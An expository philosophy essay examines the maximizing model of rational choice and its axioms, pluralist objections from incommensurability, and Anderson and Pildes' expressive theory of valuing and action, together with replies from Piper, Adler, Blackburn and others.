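# Expressive and pluralist theories of rational choice and their dispute with the maximizing model

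## The maximizing model and the two pluralist objections to it

The maximizing model of rational choice is the view that a rational agent ranks all options on one scale and chooses one that no other option outranks. It underlies mainstream economics and most of decision theory, the study of how an agent's choices should cohere with her beliefs and desires. Several philosophers reject it. Elizabeth Anderson holds that goods call for different kinds of valuing, such as love, respect or use, and that a rational action expresses the attitude that fits. Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang argue that some pairs of options cannot be ranked, because neither option is better and the two are not equally good. The model is more modest than many of its critics suppose, and some familiar complaints do not apply to it.

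### A ranking and its numbers

Decision theorists start from preference, an attitude that compares two options. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers understand preferring one option to another as judging it more desirable or more choice-worthy. An agent prefers option A to option B if she finds A at least as desirable as B but does not find B at least as desirable as A. She is indifferent between them if she finds each at least as desirable as the other. If she finds neither at least as desirable as the other, she neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them.

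Completeness is the axiom that, for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity is the axiom that if she finds A at least as desirable as B, and B at least as desirable as C, then she finds A at least as desirable as C.

Suppose a traveller prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. By transitivity, she prefers Cardiff to Amsterdam. The textbook chapter *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* pictures such preferences as a list on lined paper, with better options in higher rows and ties in the same row. Completeness ensures that every option has a row, and transitivity ensures that no option has more than one. Assigning higher numbers to higher rows produces a utility function. Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff could be numbered 1, 2 and 3, or 1, 2 and 900, because the numbers represent only the order of her preferences.

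For a finite set of options, such a function exists exactly when the preferences are complete and transitive. Completeness is necessary because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger, so single numbers cannot represent two options when neither is at least as good as the other. With infinitely many options, the two axioms may not be enough. Suppose cars vary continuously in fuel efficiency and acceleration, and a buyer ranks them by efficiency, using acceleration only to break ties. Her preferences are complete and transitive, yet no assignment of real numbers reproduces her ranking. She violates the continuity axiom, which roughly forbids sudden jumps in the ranking.

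Ordinal utilities show only the order of preference, so averaging them is meaningless. Suppose the two prizes of one coin toss have utilities 2 and 4, and those of another have utilities 0 and 5. The first toss has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. Raising the 5 to 10 preserves the order of all four prizes, but the second toss now has the higher average, 5 against 3.

### How firm the axioms are

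Transitivity has the better defence. Suppose the traveller prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam, Cardiff to Bangkok, and Amsterdam to Cardiff, and holds a ticket to Amsterdam. She should be willing to pay a small fee to swap it for Bangkok, another to swap Bangkok for Cardiff, and a third to swap Cardiff for Amsterdam. She ends up with her original ticket, having paid three fees. Philosophers call this a money pump. The philosopher John Broome argues more briefly that transitivity is part of the meaning of "better than", so anyone whose preferences are judgments about what is better is already committed to it.

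There is much less to say in favor of completeness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory suggests that a sensible agent may be unable to say whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more people to live to sixty. Some economists guarantee completeness by defining preference as whatever the agent chooses, since someone who faces a choice always does something. But this definition wrongly implies that Romeo prefers death to eloping with Juliet, because he takes poison when he could in fact elope with her. He takes it because he believes she is dead. If preference is instead a judgment that combines with belief to explain choice, an agent can lack a preference between two options.

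Many decision theorists therefore follow Richard Jeffrey and require only that an agent could fill any gaps in her preferences without breaking transitivity or any other rational requirement. This still allows them to treat a gap as a comparison the agent has not yet made. Raz and Chang think that in some cases there is no comparison left to make, because the correct verdict is that neither option is better and the two are not equal.

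### Lotteries and numbers with meaningful differences

The row numbers cannot show whether Bangkok is nearly as good as Cardiff or barely better than Amsterdam. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and then John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, showed how to determine this by offering the agent gambles.

Suppose the traveller can choose between Bangkok for certain and a lottery whose prizes are Cardiff and Amsterdam. We adjust the odds until she is indifferent, which happens, say, when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4. We set u(Amsterdam) = 0 and u(Cardiff) = 1. The lottery's expected utility, the sum of each prize's utility times its probability, is then 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4. Since she is indifferent, u(Bangkok) = 3/4 too. If a tiny chance of Cardiff had been enough to make her indifferent, Bangkok's utility would have been close to Amsterdam's.

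The endpoints were arbitrary. If Amsterdam is set at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok must be 4. The rule u′ = 4u + 1 changes every number, but the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is still three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff. Likewise, Fahrenheit and Celsius have different zeros and different-sized degrees, but the ratios between temperature differences are the same on both. Neither utility scale has a true zero, so it makes no sense to call Cardiff "twice as good" as anything. The numbers also can't be used to compare how much Cardiff means to different travellers.

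The calculation assumed that the traveller values lotteries by their expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived this from conditions on preference alone. They extended completeness and transitivity from sure prizes to lotteries and added two axioms.

- Continuity: if the agent ranks B between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- Independence: if she finds B at least as desirable as A, she finds a lottery that gives B with probability p and otherwise C at least as desirable as one that gives A with probability p and otherwise C.

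Their theorem is that an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u on outcomes such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected u. This function is unique up to the choice of zero and unit.

Both new axioms have critics. Continuity implies that some small enough risk of death is worth running for ten dollars. That may sound mad, but people take such a risk when they cross the road to pick up a ten-dollar note. The objection to independence is harder to answer. In a lottery of 100 tickets, many people prefer $2,400 for sure to a gamble in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. But when the choice is between 34 tickets that pay $2,400 and 33 that pay $2,500, with the rest paying nothing, many of the same people choose the $2,500 tickets. The two problems differ only in what 66 of the tickets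 pay, and within each problem those tickets pay the same whichever option one takes, so independence implies that they should not affect the choice. The economist Maurice Allais published the puzzle in 1953, and decision theorists still disagree about whether people should revise these preferences or theorists should reject the axiom.

### What utility is not

The word "utility" is easily misunderstood because its meaning has changed. Broome (1991), in *Utility*, recalls that Jeremy Bentham used it to mean an object's tendency to produce benefit, pleasure or happiness. In Bentham's sense, someone might choose a banana over an apple because the banana has more utility. In modern usage, the banana has more utility because she prefers it, since utility is just a number used to represent her preferences. Nobody pursues or accumulates utility in this sense, and an agent can maximize it without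 calculating anything, provided her preferences satisfy the axioms.

The model therefore does not specify what to prefer, and both a saint and a miser can maximize utility. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* gives the example of a man who prefers a side dish of mouse droppings to one of carrots. The axioms permit this preference unless it conflicts with his others, such as a wish to stay healthy. Some philosophers think this shows that the axioms are too weak to be the whole of rationality. Derek Parfit imagined someone who is indifferent to anything that will happen to him on a future Tuesday, which looks irrational even if it is consistent with everything else he wants.

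The axioms don't specify which differences between outcomes matter, and this can also leave them without content. Suppose Jack prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. A charitable interpreter can split x into "x when the alternative is y" and "x when the alternative is z", and the cycle disappears. If every such split is allowed, no pattern of choice can violate transitivity. Broome proposes distinguishing outcomes only where it is rational to prefer one to the other. This repair is sound, but it adds a view about which differences are worth caring about that the axioms themselves do not contain.

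The maximizing model is therefore compatible with people wanting more than pleasure and caring about others. A critic of the model must argue either that rational agents need not have a complete ranking of outcomes, or that a ranking of outcomes misdescribes what makes an action rational.

### Plural values and options that do not rank

Value pluralism is the view that there are several basic values that do not reduce to one. A value reduces to another when having the first consists only in having the second. In an example from Chang's *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* (2013), a painting's beauty would reduce to pleasure if being beautiful consisted only in pleasing those who look at it. Bentham thought every value reduces to pleasure, which makes him a monist. Hardly anyone denies that many different things are good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006)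 explains that pluralists and monists disagree about whether one more basic value underlies them all.

Pluralism is a claim about values, while incommensurability and incomparability are relations between options, such as two careers or two ways to spend a budget. Two options are incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good. They are incomparable when no positive value relation holds between them. Positive relations, such as "better", "worse" and "equally good", describe how two options stand to each other, whereas "not better" describes only how they do not. If those three are the only positive relations, the two terms apply to the same pairs. Chang believes there is a fourth, parity, and if she is right, incommensurable options can still be comparable.

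These definitions follow the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, but usage is inconsistent. Raz and Anderson write "incommensurable" for what is called "incomparable" here. Chang uses "incommensurable" for values that lack a common unit of measurement of the kind that inches provide for sticks.

Comparisons also need a respect in which to compare, which Chang calls a covering consideration. One career can be better than another for financial security and incommensurable with it for well-being. Chang doubts that values have any order apart from a covering consideration. Human life seems plainly more important than good food, but an emergency doctor who could save lives for 20 hours a day isn't mistaken about the value of life if she works 16 and sometimes dines well. The relevant standard for her choice is a whole life with some balance in it, and by that standard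 the meal can be the better choice.

The existence of several basic values does not imply that there are options nobody can rank. Suppose knowledge and pleasure are both basic, with neither reducible to the other or to some third thing. Suppose also that the life with more knowledge is always better, and that pleasure decides between lives equal in knowledge. Then, for any two lives, either one is better or they are tied, so no pair is incommensurable and therefore none is incomparable. This rule is crude and surely false, but it is consistent, which is enough for a counterexample.

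So rigid a rule is unnecessary in more realistic cases. Chang observes that items without a common unit can still be ranked, like priorities on a list, and that one can be better than another by a rough amount even when there is no exact amount. Bernard Williams thought there was no basis for assuming that two considerations can be weighed against each other only in terms of a third consideration they share. For example, people weigh a building's appearance against its cost without measuring beauty in money.

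Monists can fairly ask what makes one weighting of beauty and cost right and another wrong if the two share no deeper value. Pluralists have appealed to the trained judgment of a wise person, a ranking by worth to one's life, or Chang's covering values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on pluralism argues that all of these answers tend to be either mysterious or a single supervalue under a new name. Pluralists do owe an explanation, but not knowing why a comparison comes out as it does doesn't show that there is no comparison.

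Monism does not guarantee a full ranking either. Even if things are valuable only because someone desires them, a person may desire a hot bath for what baths are like and a doughnut for what doughnuts are like, and be unable to rank the two.

### Two objections, and why they come apart

The scale objection is that options do not all fit on one scale. It challenges completeness, whether as an axiom about preference or as an assumption about which options are better. The usual evidence is a pair of options such as Raz's example of a career in law and one in music, where slightly improving the legal career does not seem to make it better than the musical one.

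The promotion objection is that rational action includes honouring, respecting and staying loyal to things, as well as promoting what is good, which means bringing about as much of it as possible. A person can have reason to act in these other ways even when something else would bring about more of the good in question. Anderson presses this objection and the scale objection together, so they are easy to mistake for one.

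A public official who cares only about results could accept the scale objection alone. She might count literacy and long life as separate basic goods, and think that some gains in literacy are neither better nor worse than certain gains in longevity, nor equal to them. She would never pick a programme when a better one is available, but her ranking would not help her choose among programmes when none is better than another. Her outlook would not involve honouring or expressing anything. Amartya Sen's proposal that utilitarians treat utility as a vector, a list of several quantities, allows for this kind of view. Chang likewise denies that consequentialism, the theory that right action brings about the best consequences, needs a single unit for all values.

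A doctor might accept only the promotion objection. She will not lie to a patient, even when one lie from her would prevent five by her colleagues. She ranks her options first by whether she lies and then by how many years of healthy life her patients gain, so for any two options, either one ranks higher or they tie. She rejects the idea that truthfulness is a quantity to increase. She need not be a pluralist, since on one reading, Kant derives every duty from a single principle.

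The two objections call for different defences. A defender of the maximizing model can answer the doctor's case by including "I lie" in the description of the outcome, so that she counts as maximizing after all. Philosophers call this consequentializing. It does not help with the official's case, because his outcomes remain unranked however fully they are described. A proof that rational preferences must be complete would undermine the objection based on the official but not the one based on the doctor, whose preferences are already complete.

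Risk still creates a problem for the doctor. If no gain in health can justify a lie, she may naturally hold that no gain can justify even a small added chance of telling one. That violates the continuity axiom, so the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem provides no utility function for her, even if her ranking is complete. The problem is worse for a ban on killing the innocent, because many ordinary acts carry a tiny chance of killing someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory places the burden on the moralist, since a mature ethical theory has to explain how acts rank under risk.

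## Anderson's theory that goods are valued in different ways

Anderson bases her objections to the maximizing model on a theory of value, which she sets out in the first chapter of *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993). She begins by observing that people find a dessert delectable, a joke hilarious and a revolution liberating, but seldom find anything simply good. Anderson thinks the differences between these responses are central to understanding what value is, whereas Bentham would have explained all three by the pleasure these things give.

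### What makes something good

Anderson proposes that a thing is good if it is rational to value it. For her, valuing involves more than wanting or enjoying. Someone who values a thing has a complex of positive attitudes toward it, and these attitudes have their own standards for what she should notice, feel, think about, want and do. Loving parents are alert to their child's needs, happy when the child succeeds and alarmed when it is hurt. They give its welfare weight in their decisions and want to act in ways that show their care. These responses belong together. As Adrian Piper points out in *Making Sense of Value* (1996), a review of Anderson's book, parents who were proud of a child's achievements but merely regretful when it was in danger would not count as valuing the child at all.

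Valuing something is different from judging that it is good. Anderson imagines Max, who is dismayed to find that he is absorbed in his own good looks, although he thinks such vanity contemptible. A person can also judge something good without valuing it, as when someone is too depressed to laugh at a joke she knows is funny. On Anderson's theory, both people have something to regret, because goodness depends on which attitudes are rational and not just on what people happen to value. An attitude is rational, roughly, if people who exchanged reasons in search of a common point of view would endorse it.

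Philosophers call theories of this type fitting-attitude theories. Wlodek Rabinowicz (2013), in *Value*, gives the general formula that to be valuable is to be a fitting object of a favourable attitude. Anderson takes the idea from Franz Brentano, who defined good things as those it is correct to love. Unlike Brentano, she explains "correct" in terms of rationality and denies that there is only one favourable attitude.

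*Fitting Attitude Theories of Value*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes two difficulties for all such theories. One is that some reasons for having an attitude have nothing to do with whether its object deserves it. If people who desire happiness are less likely to get it, they have a reason not to desire it, but happiness is no less desirable.

Anderson often says that it "makes sense" to value something, but this phrase does not settle which reasons count. Piper shows that Anderson uses it in two ways. Sometimes an attitude makes sense if we can explain it intelligibly, and by that standard Max's vanity makes perfect sense. Elsewhere an attitude makes sense if the balance of reasons supports it, and then the bad effects of desiring happiness seem to count. Anderson's official definition, in terms of what others would endorse, fits the second use. She could reply that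 people who exchange reasons for their attitudes are trying to understand those attitudes as responses to their objects, so side effects are irrelevant. That seems right, but she would have to add it to the definition.

The other difficulty is circularity. If admiring a person partly means thinking her admirable, then defining the admirable as whatever it is rational to admire is not much use. Anderson can't easily avoid this, because she holds that attitudes include judgments and that norms about their proper objects help make them the attitudes they are. Some fitting-attitude theorists accept the circularity and argue that the definition is still informative about how particular values and attitudes are connected. This may be enough for Anderson's dispute with the maximizing model, because her claim that there are several ways of valuing doesn't depend on defining "good" in wholly different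 terms.

### Admiration, love, respect and use

Anderson calls a distinct way of valuing something a mode of valuation. Admiration is one such mode, and it has to be earned. People don't admire musicians who lack dedication and skill, and anyone who hears a better violinist has reason to admire her more.

Parental love works differently, because parents can love a newborn whatever its qualities. In Anderson's example, parents rave about Melissa having her father's eyes, but they don't suppose that this merits anyone's raving, and they would love her even if she had different eyes. They can dote even on an ugly face. A parent who transferred his love to a more gifted child down the street would not be loving more accurately. The neighbours also make no mistake if they don't love Melissa as her parents do, since the fitting kind of love depends on one's relationship to her.

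Anderson draws the contrast between respect and use from Kant, who distinguished things that have a price, and so can be replaced by an equivalent, from persons, who have dignity. To use something is to treat it as a means to one's own ends, so anything that serves those ends equally well is just as good. Anderson thinks the market suits goods that people properly value in this way. A Pomona College course handout, *Anderson's criticism of markets*, lists five features of market dealings as she describes them: they are impersonal, egoistic, exclusive, want-regarding and oriented to "exit" rather than "voice". Buying a toaster has all five. The customer need not know the seller, each looks after their own interests, and only the customer's household gets the benefit. The seller doesn't ask whether she needs a toaster or merely wants one. If it disappoints her, she shops elsewhere next time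 instead of taking part in decisions about how the company is run.

Anderson says that goods differ in how we should value them as well as in how much. In *Why Some Things Should Not Be for Sale*, Debra Satz describes the view that women's reproductive labor, the work of pregnancy and birth, should be respected and not used. On this view, a client who pays a woman to bear a child values her labor in the wrong way, and doubling the fee would not correct that.

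Satz also asks why reproductive labor in particular deserves a respect that rules out selling it, when people sell so many other kinds of work. This is a fair question for Anderson too, because distinguishing respect from use does not tell us which is appropriate for a given good.

Anderson argues that people learn how to value things from ideals, meaning conceptions of the kind of person or community one ought to be. An art connoisseur is supposed to cultivate an eye for subtle qualities in painting and to be appalled when someone damages a great work. A union activist is supposed to feel that an injury to one is an injury to all. There are too many worthwhile ideals, and they conflict too often, for one person to live by all of them. Two people can therefore care about different things without either being mistaken, and Anderson distinguishes what is valuable from what is important to a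 particular person.

Ideals also explain why failing to care about some goods seems worse than failing to care about others, a difference that the strength of a desire would not reveal. Someone who doesn't care about physical comfort may be a little odd, but someone who aspires to integrity and finds that she doesn't care about it will think herself base. On most evenings, she might still want a warm bed more intensely than she wants to stand up for her beliefs.

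### Two kinds of pluralism

Value pluralism is usually the claim that good things meet a variety of standards. Anderson accepts this, but she considers the variety of attitudes people take toward goods more basic and uses it to explain the variety of standards. The things that merit delight are often not the things that merit respect, so people need different standards for each. Some of her monist opponents think that all goods are proper objects of one attitude, such as desire or pleasure. She argues that if people came to understand themselves in this way, they would lose the concepts they use to tell their emotions apart and be left with a bare "pro" or "con".

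A monist can reply that he never proposed to abolish those concepts. He may agree that people should keep distinguishing awe from amusement and still hold that both matter only because of the pleasure in them. Anderson's argument is strong against monism as a way of understanding one's own life, but weaker against it as a theory of why the things in that life are worth having.

Different modes of valuation are also compatible with a complete ranking. A mother who loves her daughter and merely uses her car would let the car burn to save the girl, and she might have equally firm preferences about every other choice involving the two. But a list of these preferences could leave out most of the difference between her attitudes to the girl and to the car.

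### Why most states of affairs have only extrinsic value

Many philosophers treat value as belonging to states of affairs, meaning ways things are or could be, such as someone's being in pain. *Value Theory* (2014) defines its subject as the part of ethics concerned with which states of affairs are intrinsically good and which are intrinsically evil. Consequentialists need such a theory to determine which outcomes are best. Anderson thinks a theory of value should not start with states of affairs. People love their children, respect their colleagues and admire paintings, none of which are states of affairs.

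Anderson calls something intrinsically valuable if it makes sense to value it in itself, apart from valuing anything else. Something is extrinsically valuable if valuing it makes sense only because one values something else. Extrinsic value includes usefulness but is broader. A woman might cherish an ugly bracelet because a friend gave it to her. She doesn't want it as a means to anything, but her reason for cherishing it depends on her friendship. If the two became enemies, it would make sense for her to stop cherishing it.

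Anderson thinks most states of affairs matter only because it makes sense to care about the people or things they involve. A father may want his daughter to recover from an illness without seeking any further result, but he still wants it because he cares about her. If it made no sense to care about her, it would make no sense to care about her recovery. Likewise, the survival of a forest or the prosperity of a town matters because it makes sense to care about the forest or the town.

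If Anderson is right, caring about someone includes promoting good states of affairs but need not consist only of that. For example, a father's love for his daughter gives him reason to want her to flourish, but no reason to produce as many flourishing daughters as he can.

A consequentialist can agree with Anderson that people are valuable in themselves, that their welfare matters only because they do, and that the father has no duty to enlarge his family. He can still say that the right way to respond to valuable people is to bring about the states of affairs in which they fare best. Anderson's account of where value comes from does not rule this out, so she also has to show that love and respect sometimes require something other than good results. She tries to show this with her theory of expressive action.

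### Whether valuing requires shared norms

Anderson's most disputed claim is that a person can value something in a particular way only in a society with norms for that way of valuing. Her main example is honour. To honour someone, a person must do something that others understand as honouring her, such as applauding or showing deference. Anderson extends the point to ways of valuing in general, arguing that valuing something fully includes expressing one's regard in the world and so establishing a relationship with the thing valued. Because expression is communication, it needs public meanings, which shared norms supply.

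She uses this claim against the unlimited spread of markets. If selling something becomes normal, the norms for giving or sharing it may weaken, and everyone loses a way of valuing it, including people who never wanted to buy it. *Commodification and the Freedom to Enjoy a Common Social Meaning* (2015), a post on the libertarian blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, accepts that this can happen but denies that it matters. Suppose some people think Swedish progressive death metal is sacred and should develop only through gifts exchanged in churches. Selling it may prevent it from having the meaning they want, but nobody else has a duty to provide that meaning. This reply challenges Anderson's politics but does not address her account of valuing.

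Piper objects to Anderson's account itself. She agrees that one cannot honour a person without doing what counts socially as honouring, but thinks the example is unrepresentative. Honouring is far more like promising or proclaiming, which are public performances, than like appreciating or admiring. People who value something are normally disposed to act on it, but they may hide what they feel, lack the words for it, or try to show it and fail.

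Piper discusses a television commercial in which a man takes a woman to a candlelit dinner and hands her a jewel box. She is plainly hoping for a ring, but finds a ceramic pin with the face of a clown. The advertisers' moral is that he should have sent flowers. Piper suggests that he may have been offering himself as a clown, or telling her that he loves the madcap person behind her self-important manner. Their culture may have no accepted way to express this, or he may never have learned it. In either case, his clumsiness is not evidence that he doesn't value her.

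Piper also asks how new ways of expressing value could arise. If people could not have an attitude before there were norms for expressing it, nobody would have a motive to create the norms. Anderson herself says that when a society lacks norms for expressing attitudes its members endorse on reflection, it is rational to invent some. This implies that the members already have those attitudes before the norms exist.

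Anderson replied to Piper, and to another critic, Nicholas Sturgeon, in *Reasons, Attitudes, and Values* (1996). Her book already suggests a partial defence. Much of what she writes there requires only that a person live in a society with norms for a mode of valuation, not that she always follow them. A man who conceals his love for a colleague knows how people show love. Even the man with the clown pin depends on shared norms, since the dinner and the jewel box make it obvious that he is trying to express affection. Read this way, the condition allows for concealed and clumsy valuing, but it still can't accommodate the invention of a new mode, so Piper's objection succeeds on that point.

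In a later book, *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Piper goes further and associates Anderson's approach with conformity and conservatism. This is too harsh, since Anderson tells people to invent new norms when the old ones fail them. But she would do better to claim only that public performances such as honouring need shared norms, and that many attitudes need them for adequate expression, even if people can have those attitudes without them. Her pluralism would survive this change, because love and admiration are different attitudes whether or not anyone shows them. Much of her worry about markets would survive too, because people lose a good deal when they lose the accepted way of showing that something is precious to them, even if it is as precious to them as before.

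## How an action expresses an attitude

Anderson replies to the consequentialist that love and respect determine which reasons a person will act on, as well as which results she wants. Anderson and the law professor Richard Pildes explain how this works in *Expressive Theories of Law* (2000).

### Expression, causation and communication

An action or a statement expresses a state of mind when it manifests that state. A shrug can express indifference, and a swagger can express cockiness. People who burned the American flag in protest at the Vietnam War expressed the belief that the United States was wrong to be involved.

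Anderson and Pildes think that expressing a state of mind helps to make it real. If a father never pays attention to his daughter's interests or treats them as reasons to help her, he doesn't love her. When a father does help his daughter out of love, helping her is part of loving her. Expressing a state of mind also lets other people recognize it, if they know the context. People who see a man burning a piece of paper may not know why, but if they know that it is his draft card and that others at an antiwar rally are burning theirs, they can tell that he is expressing outrage at the draft. People can also express a feeling well or badly. An infatuated man may court a woman so awkwardly that he drives her away.

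An act need not express the state of mind that caused it. Excitement makes some people with narcolepsy fall asleep, but their sleep does not express excitement. An act can also express a state of mind that did not cause it, as when musicians play sad music without feeling sad.

Expressing a state of mind also differs from communicating it. To communicate it, a person must express it with the intention that others recognize it by recognizing that intention. A shoplifter's furtive glances express her intention to steal a purse, but she does not want anyone to know about it. Similarly, Piper's man with the clown pin may express his love even if he fails to communicate it.

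### From attitudes to reasons

An attitude is a set of responses, in which emotions connect what a person notices to how they act. When a mother sees her toddler poke a key into an electrical outlet, in her alarm she sees this as a threat, and so as an urgent reason to step in. Someone who did not care about the child might see the same thing and find no reason to act.

Anderson and Pildes conclude that expressing an attitude through action means acting on the reasons the attitude supplies. An expressive norm is therefore a rule about which goals may count as reasons for an action, given the attitude owed to someone or something. For example, norms of parental love require parents to treat their children's needs as reasons for taking care of them, and norms of democratic equality forbid citizens to treat the subordination of a racial group as a reason for classifying people by race.

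Anderson and Pildes state the general principle (E) and the form of the norms that apply it (R) as follows.

- E: Act in ways that express the right attitudes toward persons.
- R: Take (or do not take) goal G as a reason for doing A.

E does not specify which attitudes are right. A Kantian can fill it in with respect for everyone, and a care ethicist with love and concern for the people one is close to. It mentions only persons for simplicity, and the same analysis would apply to animals or ecosystems if they are valuable in themselves.

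### Two reasons for staying away from the hospital

Suppose a man has a good reason not to visit his mother in hospital: he has a contagious illness and does not want to give it to her. If he were healthy and stayed away to spare himself unpleasantness, he would seem callous, although he would be doing the same type of thing. His goal is not objectionable in itself either, because he could properly avoid watching television for the same reason. Anderson and Pildes, who adapt the example from the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, say the fault lies in the connection between the goal and the act. He should not treat his own comfort as a reason for avoiding his mother.

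The example works well against a morality that simply forbids types of act, such as lying or stealing, but less well against consequentialists, who can point out that a visit would harm the mother in the first case and probably cheer her up in the second. A better test is a man who is contagious but stays away only because hospitals depress him. His mother is just as safe, and he does what he ought to do, but his reason is callous. A consequentialist can reply that this is a defect in his character, not in his action. Anderson and Pildes accept that a man with a callous reason for staying away may also have a duty to stay away, so they have to say that he can do the right thing and still wrong his mother.

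R makes more difference before the man has decided. On the maximizing model, he could weigh the unpleasantness against the pleasure his visit would bring, and stay at home if the unpleasantness was greater. If R forbids him to treat his comfort as a reason for avoiding her, the amount of unpleasantness doesn't matter, and he should go if nothing else counts against the visit. Some defenders of maximizing would try to build this prohibition into his utility function, for example with what Robert Nozick called symbolic utility, but R excludes a consideration rather than giving it a low weight.

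Such a strict exclusion can't be right for every kind of unpleasantness. A man whose mother used to beat him may surely stay away to spare himself distress. Anderson and Pildes ask whether a person with the right attitudes would accept the goal as a reason for the act, and this test can allow the exception. But applying it takes much judgment about what a decent son would do, and the form of R does not supply it.

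### Why expression is not a goal to maximize

Anderson and Pildes compare E to the rules of grammar, which govern how people speak when they have something to say. Nobody follows those rules better by uttering more grammatical sentences, and E likewise does not require people to maximize proper expression. It regulates how they pursue their other goals. A benevolent woman who takes soup to a sick neighbour has the neighbour's recovery as her goal, because if she were aiming to be benevolent, she would be thinking about herself.

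This explains how the doctor could reasonably refuse to lie to one patient, even to prevent five lies by her colleagues. If respect governs how she treats the patient in front of her, her colleagues' lies do not give her a reason to deceive him.

Many philosophers can see why one should promote good outcomes but find any other kind of reason for action mysterious. Nye, Plunkett and Ku (2015), in *Non-Consequentialism Demystified*, argue that both kinds of reason have the same source. A good state of affairs is one that it is fitting to desire, and desiring it involves being motivated to bring it about. There is reason to do what it is fitting to be motivated to do, so there is reason to promote good states of affairs. But some motives aim simply at doing or not doing something. A feeling of obligation to keep a promise is directed at keeping it, and if that feeling is fitting, there is a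 reason to keep the promise whether or not this produces the best outcome. The argument removes the mystery, though a consequentialist can still deny that such feelings are fitting when they lead to worse results, and must then defend that denial directly.

Consequences still matter, because people express love and respect largely by pursuing what is good for others. Anderson and Pildes say the relevant consequences are those that would concern anyone who rationally cared about the people affected. They add that a fuller version of R would cover side effects, since a good goal may not justify an act with bad enough unintended results.

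People can complain about the attitude an action expresses as well as its results. If neighbours casually toss beer bottles onto someone's lawn, she has to look at the litter and pick it up. She would have the same trouble if a high wind had blown the bottles there, but the neighbours have also shown disregard for her. Anderson and Pildes call this an expressive harm, which a person suffers when others treat her according to principles that express negative or inappropriate attitudes toward her. They deny that one can add the insult to the inconvenience and minimize the total. In their view, an agent should first make sure she is acting on principles that express the right attitudes, and then apply those principles in looking after people's other interests.

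As with the truthful doctor, putting one concern first in this way is compatible with a complete ranking.

### Who decides what an act expresses

Public standards determine what an act expresses, so a person can mean well and still fail to satisfy E. Teenagers who blare a car horn late at night may intend only to signal to a friend, but they express inconsiderateness toward the neighbours, whose peace and quiet they have ignored. A visitor from another culture may unknowingly express disrespect by failing to shake hands. A book reviewer may be unaware of her contempt for a novelist, and may read his book as simpleminded because she has trouble imagining him capable of anything better.

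The people an action is directed at do not settle what it expresses either, and a whole community can be mistaken about it. In American offices, men used to compliment female colleagues on their looks, and most people thought this respectful. Anderson and Pildes argue that the habit was insulting to many women before people generally recognized the insult. Men did not treat one another this way at work, and the compliments fitted a long tradition of keeping women out of responsible positions. On this view, the meaning of an act depends on how it fits with a community's other practices and its history. Members of the community may not have noticed that meaning, but they must be able to recognize it if they examine themselves honestly.

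If practices help to determine what an act expresses, people could sometimes change the practices and keep the act. Jonker (2026), in *A Dilemma for Expressive Arguments Against Markets*, develops this thought using Paul Grice's distinction between two senses of "means". Smoke on the horizon means fire because fire causes smoke, but it means war only if people use it as a signal. Suppose someone objects that selling a certain good means disrespect. If she intends the first sense, she needs evidence that the market goes with disrespectful attitudes. If she intends the second, people could in principle keep the market and change what it signifies. Jonker thinks that Anderson and Pildes almost escape this dilemma.

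The dilemma is a serious problem for Anderson's case against markets, but less so for her account of individual action. The man who avoids his mother for his own comfort is callous because of his reason for avoiding her, and he would still be callous if conventions changed.

### Adler's objection and the reply

The legal scholar Matthew Adler (2000), in an article also called *Expressive Theories of Law*, concluded that such theories are not persuasive. He rejected the idea that an official act can be right or wrong because of what it expresses. Anderson and Pildes reconstruct his argument as a dilemma. If an act's meaning is like a sentence's meaning, it is hard to see why it should matter very much. If the act matters because it humiliates people or lowers their standing among others, then it matters morally because of its effects, which a consequentialist already counts.

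They answer that Adler has confused expression with communication. Suppose a judge tells a man convicted of a vicious crime that the state condemns what he did, but then lets him go without punishment. The public would reasonably conclude that the judge did not mean what he said. Professing an attitude can even express a contrary one. A sign at a public restroom announcing that Jews are welcome, for example, might express unease about their presence.

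Anderson and Pildes also argue that communication can matter apart from its effects on the listener's feelings. If the neighbours dump their bottles on the lawn to declare enmity, and the householder understands this, they have changed their relationship with her, however little she minds. This is a good answer to the claim that only words and feelings matter here, but a consequentialist can accept it if she thinks that friendship and enmity are themselves good and bad states of affairs.

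In his reply, *Linguistic meaning, nonlinguistic "expression," and the multiple variants of expressivism*, Adler agreed that the two sides had not been arguing about the same question. He had criticized only theories about linguistic meaning, and he took no position on theories about attitudes that an act can express without having linguistic meaning. His objection therefore does not apply to E and R. Anderson and Pildes accuse Broome of the same confusion in his 1996 review of Anderson's book. That seems a little harsh, since the book had treated expression as communication.

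### Blackburn's doubts about hidden principles

Simon Blackburn (2001), in *Group Minds and Expressive Harm*, sympathizes with the general approach but thinks that Anderson and Pildes look for principles where there are none. The teenagers with the car horn forgot about their neighbours; they were not following a principle of disregarding them. If they acted on any principle, it was something like greeting one's friends noisily. Strudler (2001), in *The Power of Expressive Theories of Law*, replies that a person can violate a principle without acting on a bad one. A drunk driver who kills someone may express disrespect for human life even though he was not acting on a principle.

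Strudler is right about this, and R can accommodate the case. R requires people to treat some goals as reasons and to reject others, and the teenagers failed to treat their neighbours' peace as a reason to be quiet. But Anderson and Pildes define expressive harm as treatment "according to principles" that express a bad attitude. That definition does not fit the teenagers' behaviour, so they should widen it to include neglect.

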